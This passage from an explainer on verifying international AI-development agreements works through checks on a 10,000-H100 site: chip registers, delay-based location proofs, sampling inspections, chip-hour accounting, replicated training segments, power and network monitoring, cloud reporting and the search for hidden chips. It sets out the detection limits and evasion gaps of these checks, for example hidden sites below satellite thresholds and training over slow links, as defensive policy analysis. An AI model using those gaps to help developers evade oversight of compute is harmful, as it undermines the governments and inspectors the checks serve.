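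The table applies these ideas to one site with 10,000 H100s. The last column draws mainly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. The ratings are one author's reading of published research, and secret government work may be more advanced.

| Check | Who must cooperate | What the central body learns without them | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Chipmaker and its government | Rough numbers from sales and customs data | Customs analysis works today; a chip register needs some engineering |
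| Declare the site | Operator and host government | The owners of most chips, but few addresses | Works today |
| Inspect the site | Operator and host government | What satellite images show of the outside | Works today |
| Read usage records | Operator or cloud company | What staff or customers choose to reveal | Works today |
| Repeat parts of a training run | Developer, operator and host government | Nothing | Early research; no full-scale system |
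| Measure power and network traffic | Operator and host government | Total power use, if the electricity supplier reports it | Power meters work today; network devices that rivals would trust are only a design |
| Use features in the chips | Chipmaker and operator | Nothing | Limited versions on sale; versions secure against governments are only a design |

### Counting chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with the chips rather than the data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could begin there, and every later owner would have to update a central register. Scher and Thiergart think such a register could be ready in under a year if governments wanted it. Scher was later the lead author of the draft treaty that would track each new chip from its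 factory to a declared data centre.

If chipmakers cooperated, a central body would know roughly how many chips a country had before that country declared any, because the host government is not involved until the chips arrive. Without their cooperation, it would have to rely on sales figures and customs data, which can reveal unusual trade through third countries but not where a particular chip went. A register also would not cover the millions of chips that companies bought before it existed, so their owners would have to declare them or someone would have to find them.

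Chips could also help to prove their own location. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 km of the server. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly cannot be in Shanghai, although the test does not identify the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart expect the system to take two to four years to set up. The method relies on a secret key inside each chip, and nobody has shown that the keys in current chips would be safe from a government with physical access to the chips.

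### Declaring and inspecting the site

The operator of the 10,000 H100s would declare where they are, who owns them and what they do. Governments may worry that a list of data centres would help an attacker choose targets, as Iran worried about its nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Unlike those two countries, however, a small country with one large data centre could not retaliate against an attack.

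Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If the operator has secretly removed 100 of the 10,000 declared chips, inspectors who pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only ten chips are gone, they would need to check about 2,600 for the same chance. Sampling the declared list cannot reveal undeclared chips in the same building, so inspectors would also have to walk the halls and count the racks.

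Between visits, cameras and joint control of the gates could show whether anyone was moving chips in or out. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on similar monitoring at missile factories. Scher and Thiergart consider all of this feasible within about two years, and argue more generally that physical access can make up for missing technology. If a government refuses to have foreign inspectors beside its chips, the central body has to rely on devices, most of which do not exist yet.

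### Accounting for the chip-hours

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are computing. Baker and colleagues therefore propose accounts much like those for nuclear material:

**unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified jobs**

Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At the speed and 40% utilisation assumed throughout, an H100 does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, nearly the whole month's supply. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000. If the accounts of chip use are accurate to within 5%, up to 360,000 chip-hours a month could go unexplained. An undeclared run of 10²⁴ FLOP could use those hours to finish in two months, while one of 10²⁵ would take more than a year and a half. A lower threshold therefore requires more accurate accounts at the sites inspectors already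 watch.

The operator's own records are the obvious place to begin, but the central body needs a way to test them. One method is to repeat small parts of the declared training:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and notes which data it used in between.
2. It gives the central body a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy. This is a short string that fixes the contents without revealing them.
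3. Afterwards, the central body picks some segments of the run at random.
4. The developer releases the weights, data and code for those segments inside a data centre that both sides trust.
5. Chips there repeat the work. If the result roughly matches the next saved copy, the segment passes.

If 50 of 1,000 segments were false, repeating 60 segments would catch at least one false one about 95% of the time. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that means repeating 6 × 10²³ operations, which would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about 18 days. So the trusted data centre would have to be fairly large. More seriously, researchers have not yet proved that a developer couldn't fake a passing result, and nobody has a system that works on the largest training runs.

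### Measuring from outside the chip

Power meters can be used to check a site without the developer's code. If the site uses clearly more electricity than the declared jobs should need, or if those jobs seem unusually slow, the chips may be doing other work. But total electricity use cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also found no published study of how often such a test raises false alarms.

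Software that also uses network and chip data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated. Even at that accuracy, most of its flags would be wrong if undeclared training were rare. If 10 of 1,000 computing jobs were undeclared training and the software were right 95% of the time about every kind of job, it would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who was trying to evade detection.

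Devices that copy a random sample of the traffic between chips would reveal more. Inspectors could compare the sample with what the declared job should produce. The operator would fear that the device was spying, and the inspectors would fear that the operator had altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, public design that both sides examine. The operator's side would take some devices apart at random to look for hidden functions, and inspectors would regularly check a sample of the sealed cases for tampering. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip might need only several months of concentrated work. Scher and Thiergart consider a more ambitious version, with a secure processor in a sealed box alongside each chip. They allow one to two years to develop it and another year to make and install it. The longer estimate seems safer for any device that rival governments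 must inspect and trust.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a cruder approach that uses existing equipment. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. To train one model together, groups have to exchange updates to all its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes 33 minutes over a connection limited to 100 megabytes a second. Sending text to 10,000 users at once takes only about 2 megabytes a second. The operator could therefore keep serving users but could hardly train a large model in the usual way, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

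A single group of 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴, so the limit works much better with a high threshold. The limit may also prevent lawful work with images and video. It may not stay useful, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

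### Chips that report on themselves

Features inside the chips could give the clearest view, because they record the computation directly. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, not to withstand tampering by a dishonest owner. The H100 also offers "confidential computing", which runs a program without exposing its data to the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, this did not yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips, so it could not be used for any large training run.

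New chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Replacing older chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Money may also not solve the problem of trust. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust chips from American designers, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

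### Cloud companies as reporters

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which the cloud company would use these records to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

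For example, suppose that the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 7 million H100-hours, and that cloud companies must report any customer who passes a quarter of it. A customer uses 2.1 million hours at each of four companies. Each company sees only 30% of the threshold, but that is enough to trigger a report, and the central body can add the four reports together to get 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To do this, it must know that the four accounts belong to the same customer. Companies would therefore have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, much as American export rules now require of chip sellers.

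President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, tried part of this. It required reports on foreign customers who used cloud companies to train large models, and on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At the 16-bit speed used here, that is about 100,000 H100s, so a site with 10,000 would have been far below the reporting threshold. The order showed that a government can write such a duty, but nobody tested whether the reporting would work against a customer who wanted to avoid it.

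A cloud company can also suspend a customer's account, which is much quicker than a court case. But European privacy law may restrict what the company can pass to a foreign authority, and a customer it turns away may find a less strict supplier in another country. Developers with their own data centres have no outside company to report them. Google both rents out chips and trains its own models, so it would have to report on itself.

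### Finding the chips that nobody declared

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into three tasks: controlling the chips that inspectors already monitor, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop. They argue that inspectors can have the power cut if they cannot tell what monitored chips are doing, and that governments could in the worst case halt the few factories that make new chips. These arguments cover only technical feasibility and leave aside legal and political obstacles, such as an operator or host government refusing to cut the power.

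Hidden chips are harder to check because inspectors do not know where to go. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier chips and traced 15.7 million to an owning company, leaving about 4.5 million. It attributed 1.12 million of those to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI matched 15% of the chips, about three million, to buildings, though a determined search that included smaller sites would match more.

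The limit of about 10 megawatts for reliable satellite detection, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single study. In the study's sample, its software recognised every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones, which look more like ordinary commercial buildings. Four sites are too few to fix the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively hiding them.

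The number of places to check rises as the threshold falls. Estimates put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s.

Whether the satellite limit is good enough depends on the rule's compute cap. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap in the proposals compared, but less than three days to reach 10²⁴. If the register of new chips worked perfectly, the search would have to succeed only once, when a country joined, because hidden sites could not get new chips after that.

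Staff may reveal a site that no instrument detects. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret data centre in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 employees it would be 18%, so staff reports also become less reliable as sites shrink. The 1% is invented, and may be too high for a government project whose staff would risk prison. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

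### Secrets and sovereignty

Checks on a training run can expose a developer's most valuable secrets, so Harack and colleagues propose running the checks in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The developer would bring in the files and use fingerprints it had handed over earlier to show that they were the files used in the training run. The central body would run its tests, and only a pass-or-fail verdict would leave the building. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so the verdict could not contain it.

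In a small trial of a related method, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Everyone involved wanted the trial to succeed, so it is weak evidence that the United States and China could trust the same technology.

Fingerprints also can't prove that a developer registered every file, only that it has produced the file it registered. The central body would still need the chip-hour accounts to look for missing work. It would also want to keep some of its tests secret, because a developer that knew them could prepare a model to pass. The developer would want proof that a secret test was not copying its model.

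Military sites are the hardest to open to inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and seal before the military moved them to a secret location. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the facilities without seeing the equipment. Governments can do this now at little cost when they choose new sites.

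Some hardware proposals would let an outside authority control chips as well as monitor them. In one, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. A central body could then stop a forbidden run by refusing to renew the licence, without asking the host government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this control as politically speculative, because the few countries that make chips, above all the United States, would gain power over computers that other countries depend on. Requiring a majority of governments to approve each decision would make the idea less threatening, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

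### From a finding to a response

If the power meters at the site with 10,000 H100s show 8% more electricity use over a month than the declared jobs should have needed, the cause could be a faulty meter, an inefficient program or an undeclared training run of about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to such unclear evidence with increasingly burdensome measures. The central body could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary pause and finally impose partial penalties. The operator has to supply the explanation, the host government has to admit the extra inspectors, and someone with authority over the site has to order the pause. If they take another month, the suspected run could pass 10²⁴ FLOP.

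The central body would also have to decide whom to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues propose making cloud companies and host governments report violations, since they should notice them before an international inspector does. The central body could treat their silence as a sign that they were involved, but a regulator with four officials might have missed a training run.

None of these studies settles who would act on a confirmed breach. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, and Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks, all of which governments would have to carry out. They hope the threat would be enough, because carrying it out would hurt both sides. A central body without such powers could publish its evidence and ask its members to stop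 the next delivery of chips. The 10,000 chips already installed would keep running until the operator or the host government switched them off.
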